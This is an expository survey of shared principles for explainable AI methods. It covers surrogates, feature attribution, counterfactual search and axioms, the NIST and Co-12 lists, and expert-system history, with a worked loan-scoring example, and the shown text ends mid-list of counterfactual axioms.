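# Shared principles for explainable AI methods and their use in comparing and criticising them

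## Explanation methods and what a principle demands of them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Its main product is the explanation method, a procedure that takes an AI model, and often one of its outputs, and returns an account of why the model behaves as it does. Many such methods exist. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 617 papers on explainability at three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. They used a language model to read the papers, and its answers agreed with their own in 88% of a hand-checked sample of 25. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that two methods can give conflicting explanations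 of the same output of the same model.

Some researchers have therefore looked for principles. A principle here is a general statement of what explanation methods do, or ought to do, that does not depend on any one technique. *Approaching Principles of XAI*, by Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber, proposes five principles.

### Why a trained model is hard to understand

Older AI systems were easier to explain. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on rules that people had written by hand, so explaining a conclusion mostly meant translating those rules into English. MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections, could answer questions about its rules in this way. Modern models learn from data instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the training procedure people design determines how a model learns, but not what it learns. A neural network's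 rules are only implicit in its learned numbers, and Ronge and colleagues stress that someone has to find and extract them before anyone can translate them.

Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons why a trained model can be a black box. The first is that outsiders may have no access to its internals, as when a company keeps its scoring formula secret. The second is that an observer may have every number in the model and still not understand them, because there are millions and they depend on one another. Disclosure solves only the first problem. Even a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, can be incomprehensible if it grows too large or if its input features mean nothing to a person.

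### What an explanation method takes in and returns

Dembinsky and colleagues treat an explanation method as a mathematical function. Its input is the thing to be explained, usually a model together with one of its decisions, and its output is the information that explains it. For a network that classifies photographs, the input might be the network and its label for one picture, and the output a heatmap of the regions that counted most towards that label.

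In practice, explanation methods take more inputs than the model and the decision. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study methods that work from a sample of data, and they list the sample among the inputs. One of their examples has a classifier with two yes-or-no features, and so four possible cases. On a sample of two cases, the value of the second feature is enough to account for a certain decision. Once a third case is added to the sample, that value is no longer enough, although the classifier and the decision are the same. The user's settings are inputs too. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single decision, depends on how the user defines "around", and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has made clear which aspect of the explanation this choice should control.

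Methods also differ in what they output. Many return a second, simpler model as the explanation, but philosophers of science generally use "explanation" to mean statements about the causes of something. Mittelstadt suggests treating the simpler model as a tool that a person can use to derive such statements.

An explanation is *post hoc* when a method produces it for a model that was not designed to be understood. An explanation is *local* if it accounts for one output, such as why a lender's model refused a particular applicant, and *global* if it accounts for the whole model, such as how it scores applicants in general. Post hoc explanations can be local or global.

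### A refused loan

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, opens with a loan applicant whom an automated system has turned down, and who wants to know why, whether the decision was fair and what would have to change. A small version of that case is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose a lender computes a score from an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and from a late mark, which is 1 for someone with a history of late payment and 0 for anyone else:

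score = income − debt − ½ × debt × late mark

A score below 20 means refusal. The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and a late mark. Some methods need a second case for comparison, called the reference input or baseline. Here the baseline is a person with a higher income, less debt and no late mark.

| | Income | Debt | Late mark | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30 | 20 | 1 | 0 | Refused |
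| Reference input | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Approved |

Suppose the lender hides the formula, so that the applicant knows only her own details and the refusal. The formula is far simpler than any neural network, but its inputs interact, as a network's do. A late mark makes every unit of debt count for half as much again, so there is no single answer to how much debt matters. Anyone who doubts an explanation of the refusal can check it against the formula, whereas for a neural network there is usually nothing comparable to check against, which Dembinsky and colleagues count among the things that make explanations hard to evaluate.

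### The main families of methods

**Interpretable models.** An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The usual examples are short decision trees, small sets of rules and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs). The model is its own explanation, so no post hoc method is needed. A lender using such a model would publish the formula, and the applicant could work out her score by hand. People disagree about whether interpretable models should replace black boxes in important decisions.

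A **surrogate** is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original model, either everywhere or near one input. LIME builds a local surrogate by altering the input many times, recording how the output changes, and fitting a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the altered inputs closest to the original one. Other methods imitate the whole model, for instance by extracting a decision tree from it. Ronge and colleagues warn that even a good extracted tree does not guarantee that the original model works in the same way. A local surrogate would give the applicant a weighted sum of income, debt and late mark that approximates the lender's scores for people in a similar position.

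**Feature attribution** methods give each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. The number can be positive or negative, and for images the numbers usually appear as a heatmap. The applicant would get three numbers, one each for income, debt and the late mark. In some methods, these add up to the 40-point difference between her score and the reference input's.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. Buchholz (2022) gives the standard example in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, where a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan at £45,000. Producing such an explanation does not require looking inside the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues find most of the field vague about its aims, but they consider counterfactual explanations an exception because finding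 the smallest change that alters a decision is a definite task.

**Analysis of internals.** Some researchers study what happens between input and output. The best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which relates a network's internal mechanisms to its behaviour. Barez and colleagues recount an early result from 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the layers of an image classifier and found that the early layers detected edges while deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns. For the applicant, the explanation would describe an intermediate step in computing her score, in which the late mark triggered an extra penalty for her debt.

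The families overlap. LIME fits a surrogate, but most people use its weights as feature attributions. Other authors also group the methods differently. Dembinsky and colleagues put counterfactuals under explanations by example, and add separate classes for natural-language explanations and for explanations that use concepts (human-level properties, such as a visual pattern, that a method finds in the model's intermediate layers).

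Researchers and users favour different families of methods. Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 31% were on concept-based work, 19% on mechanistic interpretability and 18% on feature attribution. When they surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 24 named feature attribution, and those 24 had used 16 different techniques. Just over half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, the survey suggests that most users choose without much guidance on which technique suits which purpose.

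### Principles, axioms, categories and metrics

Guidance on choosing a method comes in several forms, and authors often give one the name of another.

NIST (2021), the US standards agency, includes explanation accuracy among its principles for explainable AI, meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Researchers more often call this faithfulness. The principle applies equally to heatmaps and counterfactuals, but it does not include a procedure for deciding whether a given method complies.

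An *axiom* is a principle stated exactly enough that one can prove whether a method satisfies it. Amgoud and colleagues consider ten axioms, including Success, which requires a method to return at least one explanation for every question. Formally, L(Q) ≠ ∅ for every question Q, where L(Q) is the set of explanations that method L returns for Q.

This exactness is most useful when requirements conflict, because they can sound compatible when stated loosely. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method of the kind they study can satisfy Success together with three other requirements: that an explanation uses only facts of the case at hand, that it contains nothing superfluous, and that explanations of different decisions never fit the same possible case. The last requirement would be broken if one applicant were told that an income of 30 is sufficient for refusal and another that the absence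 of a late mark is sufficient for approval, since a third person with an income of 30 and no late mark would then be due both decisions.

A *category* in a taxonomy sorts methods without setting a standard for them to meet. One common category, "model-agnostic", covers methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any type of model. Calling a method model-agnostic describes it but doesn't judge it. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, merged the categories from more than 50 surveys into a single scheme, which can help users find a method with the traits they need. Principles also cut across categories. LIME and tree extraction both replace something complicated with something simpler, but they are far apart in the taxonomy of Ronge and colleagues because LIME is local and returns feature scores, while tree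 extraction is global and returns a whole model.

An *evaluation metric* is a procedure for giving the quality of an explanation a numerical score. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) examines Deletion AUC, a popular metric for the faithfulness of feature attributions. The evaluator blanks out the features that the attribution ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step; the metric is the area under the resulting curve. An early, steep fall in confidence counts in the explanation's favour. But confidence may also fall because a partly blanked image looks so unlike the training data that the model fails on it, whether or not the attribution picked out the right features. A method can therefore score well on the metric and still violate the principle behind it. There is also no single agreed metric for each principle. Dembinsky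 and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and 18 of those groups directly target faithfulness, which they call fidelity.

The literature does not consistently distinguish terms such as "axiom" and "principle". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) introduces three "proxies for explanation quality" and then calls them axioms. The fifth axiom in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is that an explanation must be interpretable and actionable for the people who actually receive it, and the paper adds that no current metric captures this. As worded, this requirement also leaves nothing to prove, so it is a sensible principle rather than an axiom.

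### Descriptive and normative principles

A descriptive principle describes what explanation methods do. An example is "Every explanation is simpler than the model it explains", which a single method would refute by returning something more complicated than the model. A normative principle, such as NIST's explanation accuracy, sets out what methods ought to do. An unfaithful heatmap does not refute that principle, but it can be criticised for violating it. Common practice cannot establish a normative principle either. The popularity of feature attribution, for example, does not show that a loan applicant ought to receive feature attributions.

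Ronge and colleagues want their principles to do both jobs, and compare their approach in this respect with that of Buchholz, who ties the normative part to a purpose. For Buchholz, a person ought to use a method if and only if it furthers the purpose for which someone wants the explanation, which depends on what needs explaining, to whom and why. An applicant who hopes to get a loan next year has good reason to ask for a counterfactual. A regulator who suspects the lender of treating late payers too harshly may need a global account of the formula rather than a list of changes that would have got one applicant approved.

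## Where the principles come from and how they are justified

Ronge and colleagues draw their five principles from the history of AI and from a survey of current explanation methods. Other researchers have based their lists on other grounds, including a public consultation, a reading of the literature and the philosophy of science. Several requirements appear in more than one list. But some of these grounds show only what people do or will accept, not what they ought to do.

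### The lessons of expert systems

The history starts with the perceptron, an early neural network that its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, presented primarily as a model to explain the brain. He conceded that the model was incomplete, but it was simple enough to analyse, unlike the brain.

The need to explain AI arose with expert systems. Ronge and colleagues date this to the late 1970s, although the first journal article on the expert system MYCIN, from 1973, already included simple explanations. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, these explanations began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was working on, written in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's requests for information to a physician, so they wrote a translator.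 Later, a user could type WHY repeatedly to follow the chain of reasoning up to the program's overall goal, or HOW to explore its other branches.

When the MYCIN team surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. But MYCIN's own explanations often fell short. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the team reviewed poor answers that MYCIN had given to users. Many failed because MYCIN contained no information about why its rules were sound. Others failed because it took no account of earlier exchanges, or misread a question that could mean four or five different things depending on who typed it. Moore and Swartout later called the basic mistake the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that a program explains its conclusion by repeating the rules that led to it.

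*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) illustrates the mistake with a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. To explain how it had accounted for a patient's thyroid condition, the program listed operations such as adding the condition to the "reasons of reduction" and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Several of these steps were just record-keeping, and the list indicated only indirectly that the dose would go down. The medical reason for a lower dose was not in the code, because the programmers needed it to write the program but the program did not need it to run.

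One remedy was to track what the listener knew. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, first published in 1979, Clancey points out that MYCIN had no model of its user and so never adapted its explanations. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's roughly 450 rules to teach medical students. The student played the consultant, requesting facts about a patient and proposing diagnoses, and GUIDON compared each step with MYCIN's. It recorded which rules the student seemed to know and chose its next remark accordingly. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes the project as a way to test the assumption that students would understand rules that came from experts. The rules alone were not enough, and he added justifications for individual rules and a level that grouped them into patterns.

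Swartout's remedy was to record the reasons while the program was being written. XPLAIN contains an automatic programmer that writes the advice program from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* holds medical facts, for example that low potassium and too much digitalis can each cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The *domain principles* hold general methods, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition adds to the drug's dangerous effects. The automatic programmer searches the facts for every condition that fits the method. It finds low potassium and high calcium, writes a dose check for each, and records how it derived them. When a physician asks why the program needs a potassium reading, XPLAIN uses this record to explain the causal chain from low potassium to the dangerous rhythm. If the physician then asks the same about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points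 out the similarity.

Ronge and colleagues take their principle of embedment from these systems, but the evidence for it is uneven. GUIDON had a student model because a tutor has to know what the pupil knows. This does not show that a program needs a similar model of a physician who only wants advice. The complaints from the MYCIN team's seminars are better evidence because they came from the use of a consultation program. Swartout's 1979 trials also support the principle. Medical students and fellows asked questions aloud while using the digitalis program. They asked about its methods and reasons, and sometimes about what its own questions meant. One was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could also be abnormal. The trials were informal, and XPLAIN did not address questions about what the program's questions meant.

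Better explanations did not prevent the decline of expert systems either. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, when little new research on explanation appeared. It links this period to the general decline of expert systems and to doubts about whether AI could produce useful tools. The history therefore shows that researchers repaired a known fault, but not that the repair won users over. Mueller and colleagues, who include Clancey, predict that builders of explanations for neural networks will have to relearn many of the same lessons.

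### From nine dimensions to five principles

Ronge and colleagues next sort current methods along nine dimensions. The first two are the explanation's goal and its target group. The next four are technical: whether the explanation is built into the model or post hoc, how many types of model the method works on, how the method gets its information, and whether the explanation is local or global. The last three are what the explanation concerns (the input features or the model's computation), what form it takes (highlighted features, examples, parts of the model or a surrogate), and how the user sees it (as pictures, text or numbers).

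They then follow four published methods through this scheme. The methods differ technically, but the claims about goals and users are weak in every case. LIME's developers ran several user studies but tested their main goal, trust, only with simulated users. The developers of a method that writes sentences about images called it useful for non-experts but reported no user study. Another team extracted decision trees from models and showed that people could read the trees, but not that reading them helped anyone understand the original model. The developers of the fourth method, which highlights the inputs that matter to a transformer (a type of neural network), claimed it was fairly intuitive but evaluated only its technical side. Ronge and colleagues picked these four as telling examples, so the cases illustrate a gap in testing but don't show how common it is.

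From the history and the taxonomy they derive three principles that, in their view, current methods already follow:

- *Computing edges*: a method explains a decision through the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the decision changes. It may display the boundary, as a decision tree does, or only make use of it, as a counterfactual explanation does by moving a case to the other side.
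- *Dimensionality reduction*: an explanation is simpler than what it explains. It may cover a single decision, replace the model with a smaller one, or leave out most of the input features.
- *Traceability or blaming*: an explanation attributes the output to something. Traceability means attributing it to parts and steps of the model, and blaming means attributing it to input features.

They propose two more for the future, because they find both underrepresented in current work:

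- *Embedment*: an explanation should fit what its recipient already knows and the setting in which they will use it. Developers therefore have to choose a target group and learn what matters in its field.
- *Scientific testing*: researchers should validate a method by experiment, on models and on people. They should also do so on shared data, so that the result does not depend on the developers' own use case.

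On the descriptive side, Ronge and colleagues argue that every path through the taxonomy must follow at least one of the first three principles. The taxonomy guarantees this because it allows an explanation to concern either the input features or the model's computation, and the third principle covers both. Only a method outside the taxonomy could be an exception. One candidate is a method that returns the training cases that most influenced a decision, since it attributes the output neither to input features nor to parts of the model.

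The other two principles are easier to test. Ronge and colleagues claim only that most methods compute edges, partly because most methods are for models that sort cases into classes. They make a stronger claim about dimensionality reduction, arguing that a global explanation necessarily leaves out the influence of single cases and a local one leaves out the model as a whole. But if the lender in the loan example published its formula, the applicant could use it to see both the general rule and her own score. Ronge and colleagues could reply that the lender had already simplified when it chose such a short formula. That is reasonable, but it turns a principle about explanations into one about the design of models.

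Also, if no method can avoid simplifying, there is no point in advising people to simplify. The history of early expert systems provides a better argument, because their recaps were long, full of implementation details and of little help to users. This would be a reason to simplify even if no current method did so. Embedment and scientific testing depend entirely on arguments that don't rest on what current methods do, because the complaint is that current practice neglects both principles. Scientific testing is justified because without a test nobody knows whether a method works. The case for embedment depends on how closely today's users resemble the physicians and students of the 1970s and 1980s.

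### What a consultation can establish

NIST chose a more public route. It released a draft in 2020, held a workshop and invited comments before it published the final version. There Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out four principles:

1. *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. These can be of any quality.
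2. *Meaningful*: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
3. *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation is faithful, either to the reason for an output or to the system's process.
4. *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The fourth principle is the most unusual, because it constrains the system as well as its explanations. Phillips and colleagues use the example of a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird, and given a picture of a bird that is too blurred, it should report that it cannot name the species. Similarly, a lender's model trained only on data from people with salaries would have to withhold a score from someone without one, because no explanation of the score could make up for the missing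 data.

Google (2020) objected that the draft seemed to assume that every AI system needs explaining and that every explanation should meet all four principles. People who dislike a film recommendation can scroll past it, but a system that reviews loan applications may need to follow the principles more literally. The company also argued that the principles conflict. An accurate explanation of how the language model GPT-3 produces an output from its 175 billion weights would be incomprehensible, so any explanation that people could understand would have to simplify. Google added that a general account of how a system works is sometimes more useful than reasons for individual outputs.

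The final text addresses several of these points. The draft called for reasons for "all outputs", while the final version refers to "outputs and/or processes" and says that some AI systems may need no explanation. It also says that a detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to some audiences, and that a brief one can be clear but incomplete.

Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), writing for the company Truera in *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, proposed adding requirements. They wanted explanations to be thorough enough to justify a prediction, identify the features that truly drive it, and keep personal data private. They listed stability, a model's ability to cope with changes in people and data, as another core part of trust. They also wanted knowledge limits to cover bias, because a model can be very confident and still repeat human prejudice. Their other proposed addition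 to knowledge limits was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. None of these became a principle of its own, and the final definition of knowledge limits mentions neither bias nor calibration.

This record shows that consultation can catch errors, since objectors found an overstatement that the final wording no longer contains. But agreement among participants does not make a principle correct, and the participants had interests. Google, which builds large neural networks, warned against rules that such networks cannot meet. Datta and colleagues recommended accurate estimates of Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, and cited Datta and Sen's own work on them. Their arguments may still be right, but they need to be judged on their merits, and NIST's procedure does not show why it accepted some arguments and left out others.

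### What a literature review can establish

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, offer the longest of the lists, twelve properties of a good explanation that they call Co-12. Six concern its content:

- *correctness*: it is true of the model;
- *completeness*: it covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible;
- *consistency*: identical inputs get identical explanations;
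- *continuity*: similar inputs get similar explanations;
- *contrastivity*: it helps to answer "why not?" and "what if?";
- *covariate complexity*: the features it mentions, and their interactions, are ones that people can understand.

Three concern presentation. *Compactness* is about the explanation's size, *composition* about its format and organisation, and *confidence* about whether it includes a measure of certainty. The remaining three concern the user. *Context* is relevance to the user's needs, *coherence* is agreement with what the user already believes, and *controllability* is how much the user can influence the explanation.

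Nauta and colleagues present the twelve properties alongside a large review. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. A third of these evaluated the method with anecdotes alone, usually a few examples that looked convincing, and only a fifth included a study with users. These figures support Ronge and colleagues' complaint about testing, which they based on four chosen cases.

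Nauta and colleagues took the properties from conceptual writing about what makes an explanation good, not from the count. They merged terms that meant much the same, and only then used the result to sort the papers. If they had taken common practice as the standard, evaluation by anecdote would have been acceptable, but they treat it as a failing. They keep coherence separate from correctness because a picture that looks right to a person may not show how the model reached its decision.

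The case for each property therefore depends on the reasons behind it, and some reasons are stronger than others. Compactness is well supported because human attention is limited. Confidence is more doubtful, because people are bad at interpreting probabilities, and Nauta and colleagues report disagreement about whether an explanation should include its own likelihood of being true. The properties can also conflict. A complete explanation of a large model could not be compact, and the list alone gives no basis for choosing between completeness and compactness.

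### Arguments from harm and from truth

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue from the damage that black boxes do. They are writing about interpretable models, not about post hoc explanations, and they give five principles:

1. An interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make it easier for people to understand.
2. Such a model does not necessarily create trust. It lets people decide whether to trust it.
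3. Nobody should assume that interpretability costs accuracy.
4. Developers should expect to revise their measures of both performance and interpretability as they work.
5. For high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models if possible, rather than black boxes with explanations attached.

The first principle has a mathematical form. Developers look for the model *f* that minimises

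(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

where the first term is the average error over n training examples zᵢ, and C sets how much accuracy the developers would give up for a model that is easier to understand. For a decision tree the penalty might be the number of leaves, the end points at which the tree gives an answer. There may also be hard constraints, for instance that a higher income must never lower an applicant's score.

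Only the fourth and fifth principles recommend anything directly. The first is a definition, and the second and third correct what Rudin and colleagues see as common mistakes. The fifth depends heavily on the third, because giving up black boxes would be a much harder choice if it meant more wrong decisions. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 inputs, so typing errors occur and affect the outcome, yet it seems no more accurate than a tiny decision tree with a couple of variables. They also argue more generally that many problems have a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate, and that the more of these there are, the more likely at least one is interpretable.

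This is better support than a survey of practice could give, because someone could show it to be wrong. But it covers some kinds of AI better than others, since the evidence that Rudin and colleagues cite comes mostly from tables of data and image recognition. Google wrote that replacing GPT-3 with a much simpler model could significantly reduce accuracy on many tasks, and Datta and colleagues also expected neural networks to often outperform interpretable models. The words "if possible" in the fifth principle allow for such cases. There is less disagreement about low-stakes uses, since Rudin and colleagues think that advertising, for example, probably doesn't need an interpretable model.

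Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the philosophers' answers to mechanistic interpretability, where the same problem has arisen in practice. Two research groups analysed the same task and arrived at explanations that both looked valid but described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a chain of causes, and make predictions that could fail. They then rank the qualifying explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

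They take the virtues from four traditions. Bayesian accounts contribute *accuracy*, the probability of the observed data if the explanation E is correct, written P(x_T | E), and *co-explanation*, the ability to account for several observations together better than one at a time. Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, which is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. From Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim comes the appeal to general laws. The physicist David Deutsch supplies the idea that a good explanation is *hard to vary*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this through

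hv(E) = log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this value. Suppose someone explains the lender's decisions with the rule "incomes below 35 mean refusal". The rule fits the applicant and the reference input. It fails for a person with an income of 34 and no debt, whose score of 34 is enough for approval. If an exception for people without debts improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity, the original rule was not hard to vary.

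Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish description from norm more sharply than the other authors do. They call the properties that researchers *should* prize virtues, and the ones that researchers *do* prize values. They use this distinction to criticise current practice, which they find neglects simplicity, general laws and explanations that unify many findings. Their norms depend on the philosophers being right about what makes an explanation likely to be true, and they refer readers to other work for most of that case. The case for simplicity is especially unsettled, because they list three ways of measuring it that can rank the same explanations differently, and because a trained network may well work in a complicated way.

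### Which demands recur

The table matches the lists by what they demand, although the wording often differs. A dash means that the list has no such item.

| Demand | Ronge and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Rudin and colleagues | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be true of the model | Part of scientific testing | Explanation accuracy | Correctness | A reason for principle 5 | Accuracy |
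| Show how the model works | Traceability | Part of explanation accuracy | Completeness | Principle 1 | Chain of causes |
| Be simple | Dimensionality reduction | – | Compactness | One possible constraint | Simplicity |
| Fit the recipient or field | Embedment | Meaningful | Context, coherence | Principle 1 | – |
| Contrast with an alternative | Computing edges | – | Contrastivity | – | – |
| Be open to testing | Scientific testing | – | – | – | Falsifiability, fruitfulness |
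| Signal doubt | – | Knowledge limits | Confidence | – | – |
| Assign shares to input features | Blaming | – | – | – | – |
| Exist at all | – | Explanation | – | – | – |
| Treat similar inputs alike | – | – | Consistency, continuity | – | – |
| Replace black boxes where possible | – | – | – | Principle 5 | – |
| Appeal to general laws | – | – | – | – | General laws |

Truth, insight into the model's workings, simplicity and fit to the recipient recur most often. Their recurrence gives them some support because the authors had different aims and methods, but the authors also read one another and the same predecessors. Phillips and colleagues discuss Rudin's work. Ronge and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues both take the demand for contrast from Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation, so the two entries for contrast amount to one argument.

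Blaming, the principle that an explanation should score the importance of features, appears only in the list that sets out to describe current practice. Yet Nauta and colleagues found that such scores were the most common type of explanation in the papers they reviewed. Rudin and colleagues criticise the version for images, the heatmap. They compare it to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't say how.

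If a demand is missing from these lists, that is only weak evidence against it, because most of the authors expect their lists to have gaps. Ronge and colleagues say their principles are neither exclusive nor complete, and offer them as a basis for discussion. They add that their scheme may miss some current or future methods, since a general taxonomy that tried to cover every unusual case would become arbitrary. Rudin and colleagues did not mean their five principles to be exhaustive, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the same of their virtues, and Phillips and colleagues expect theirs to be refined further.

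## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

The first of the five principles that Ronge and colleagues propose is computing edges, which means explaining a decision through the decision boundary. In the loan example, the boundary depends on whether the applicant has a late mark. An applicant without one needs an income of at least 20 plus her debt to be approved, and an applicant with one needs at least 20 plus one and a half times her debt.

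Decision trees, counterfactuals and linear classifiers rely most clearly on the decision boundary. A drawing of a linear classifier usually shows just its boundary. J. L. Weiner's program BLAH used counterfactuals as early as 1980. Other methods rely on the boundary less obviously. Ronge and colleagues count LIME among them, because the prediction changes when one of LIME's altered inputs crosses the boundary.

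The principle describes decision trees and counterfactuals better than it describes methods that perturb inputs. A perturbation method that uses the model's score can measure a change in the score even when the decision stays the same. Clearing the applicant's late mark, for example, would raise her score from 0 to 10, but she would still be well below the threshold.

### Why this decision and not another

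Ronge and colleagues justify the principle with a finding from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had expected. He calls what happened the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

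People often leave the foil unstated, but it determines what counts as a good answer. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Lipton also argues that contrastive questions are easier to answer, because only the differences matter. For example, an explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" only needs to mention the six legs, not the wings or eyes.

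Facts and foils are outcomes, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes an input. Miller's finding therefore supports counterfactuals only when the change matches the contrast the person has in mind. Suppose the loan applicant has a colleague who also has an income of 30, but a debt of only 10 and no late mark. His score is 20, so the lender approved him. If she asks why the lender refused her and not him, the answer is her higher debt and her late mark. An income of 50 would have got her the loan, but this doesn't answer her question, because she and her colleague earn the same.

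Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all questions have a foil. In their view, some people ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and need an unbroken chain of causes. A regulator who wants to know how the lender's formula works is closer to this case. The argument from contrast is strongest for people surprised by a decision, including most refused applicants. Lim and Dey also provide some evidence for it from user studies of software, in which "why not" questions were common.

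### Finding the nearest input with a different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. Given an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, the task is to find the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and d measures how far the new input is from the original. The program solves for x′, increases the weight λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The model stays fixed. The search can end at a local optimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

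For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people in the data from the median value of feature k. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies widely. Adding plain differences, rather than squares, favours changes to only a few features. The formula breaks down for a rare yes-or-no feature such as the late mark, whose MAD is zero. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases.

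For the loan, f is the score and y′ is 20. Suppose two lenders use the same formula but have different customers. The MAD is 10 for income and 5 for debt at lender A, and 5 for income and 10 for debt at lender B. One customer in ten has a late mark at each lender, so the standard deviation of late marks is 0.3.

| Change | New score | Distance at lender A | Distance at lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
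| Income rises to 50 | 20 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Debt falls to about 6.7 | 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Debt falls to 10, no late mark | 20 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| No late mark | 10 | Still refused | Still refused |

The applicant and the formula are the same at both lenders, but the nearest counterfactual is a higher income at lender A and a lower debt at lender B. With squared differences and no scaling, the nearest counterfactual changes all three features, giving an income of 35, a debt of 15 and no late mark.

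### Which change is the explanation?

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what each person can change and how likely the change is. They do not claim that any one distance measure is correct.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, puts more weight on closeness, because a distant counterfactual can include changes that make no difference. For example, the approved reference input differs from the applicant in income, debt and late mark. Someone who saw only that comparison might think the applicant had to match all three, when an income of 50 would have been enough.

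This is a good reason to reject idle changes, but it does not single out one explanation, because none of the three successful changes in the table has an idle part. Even in the third, the applicant would fall short if she only reduced her debt to 10 or only had the late mark removed.

Freiesleben cites Ruth Byrne's summary of work in psychology, according to which people tend to imagine changes to events that were exceptional, recent or under someone's control. The applicant might therefore naturally regret the late payment, but clearing that mark alone would not have changed the decision. Which change to present depends on what she wants to know and what she can do, and the formula accounts for this only if someone builds it into the distance measure.

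### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

Instead of asking how near a counterfactual should be, Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask what it should guarantee. They treat an explanation as a list of feature values, and consider nine axioms:

- *Success*: every case gets at least one explanation.
- *Non-Triviality*: no explanation is empty.
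- *Equivalence*: cases with the same decision get the same explanations.
- *Feasibility*: an explanation lists only values that the case has.
- *Coreness*: an explanation lists only values that every case with the same decision has.
- *Sceptical Validity*: if all the listed values of the case change, to anything else, and the rest stay the same, the decision changes.
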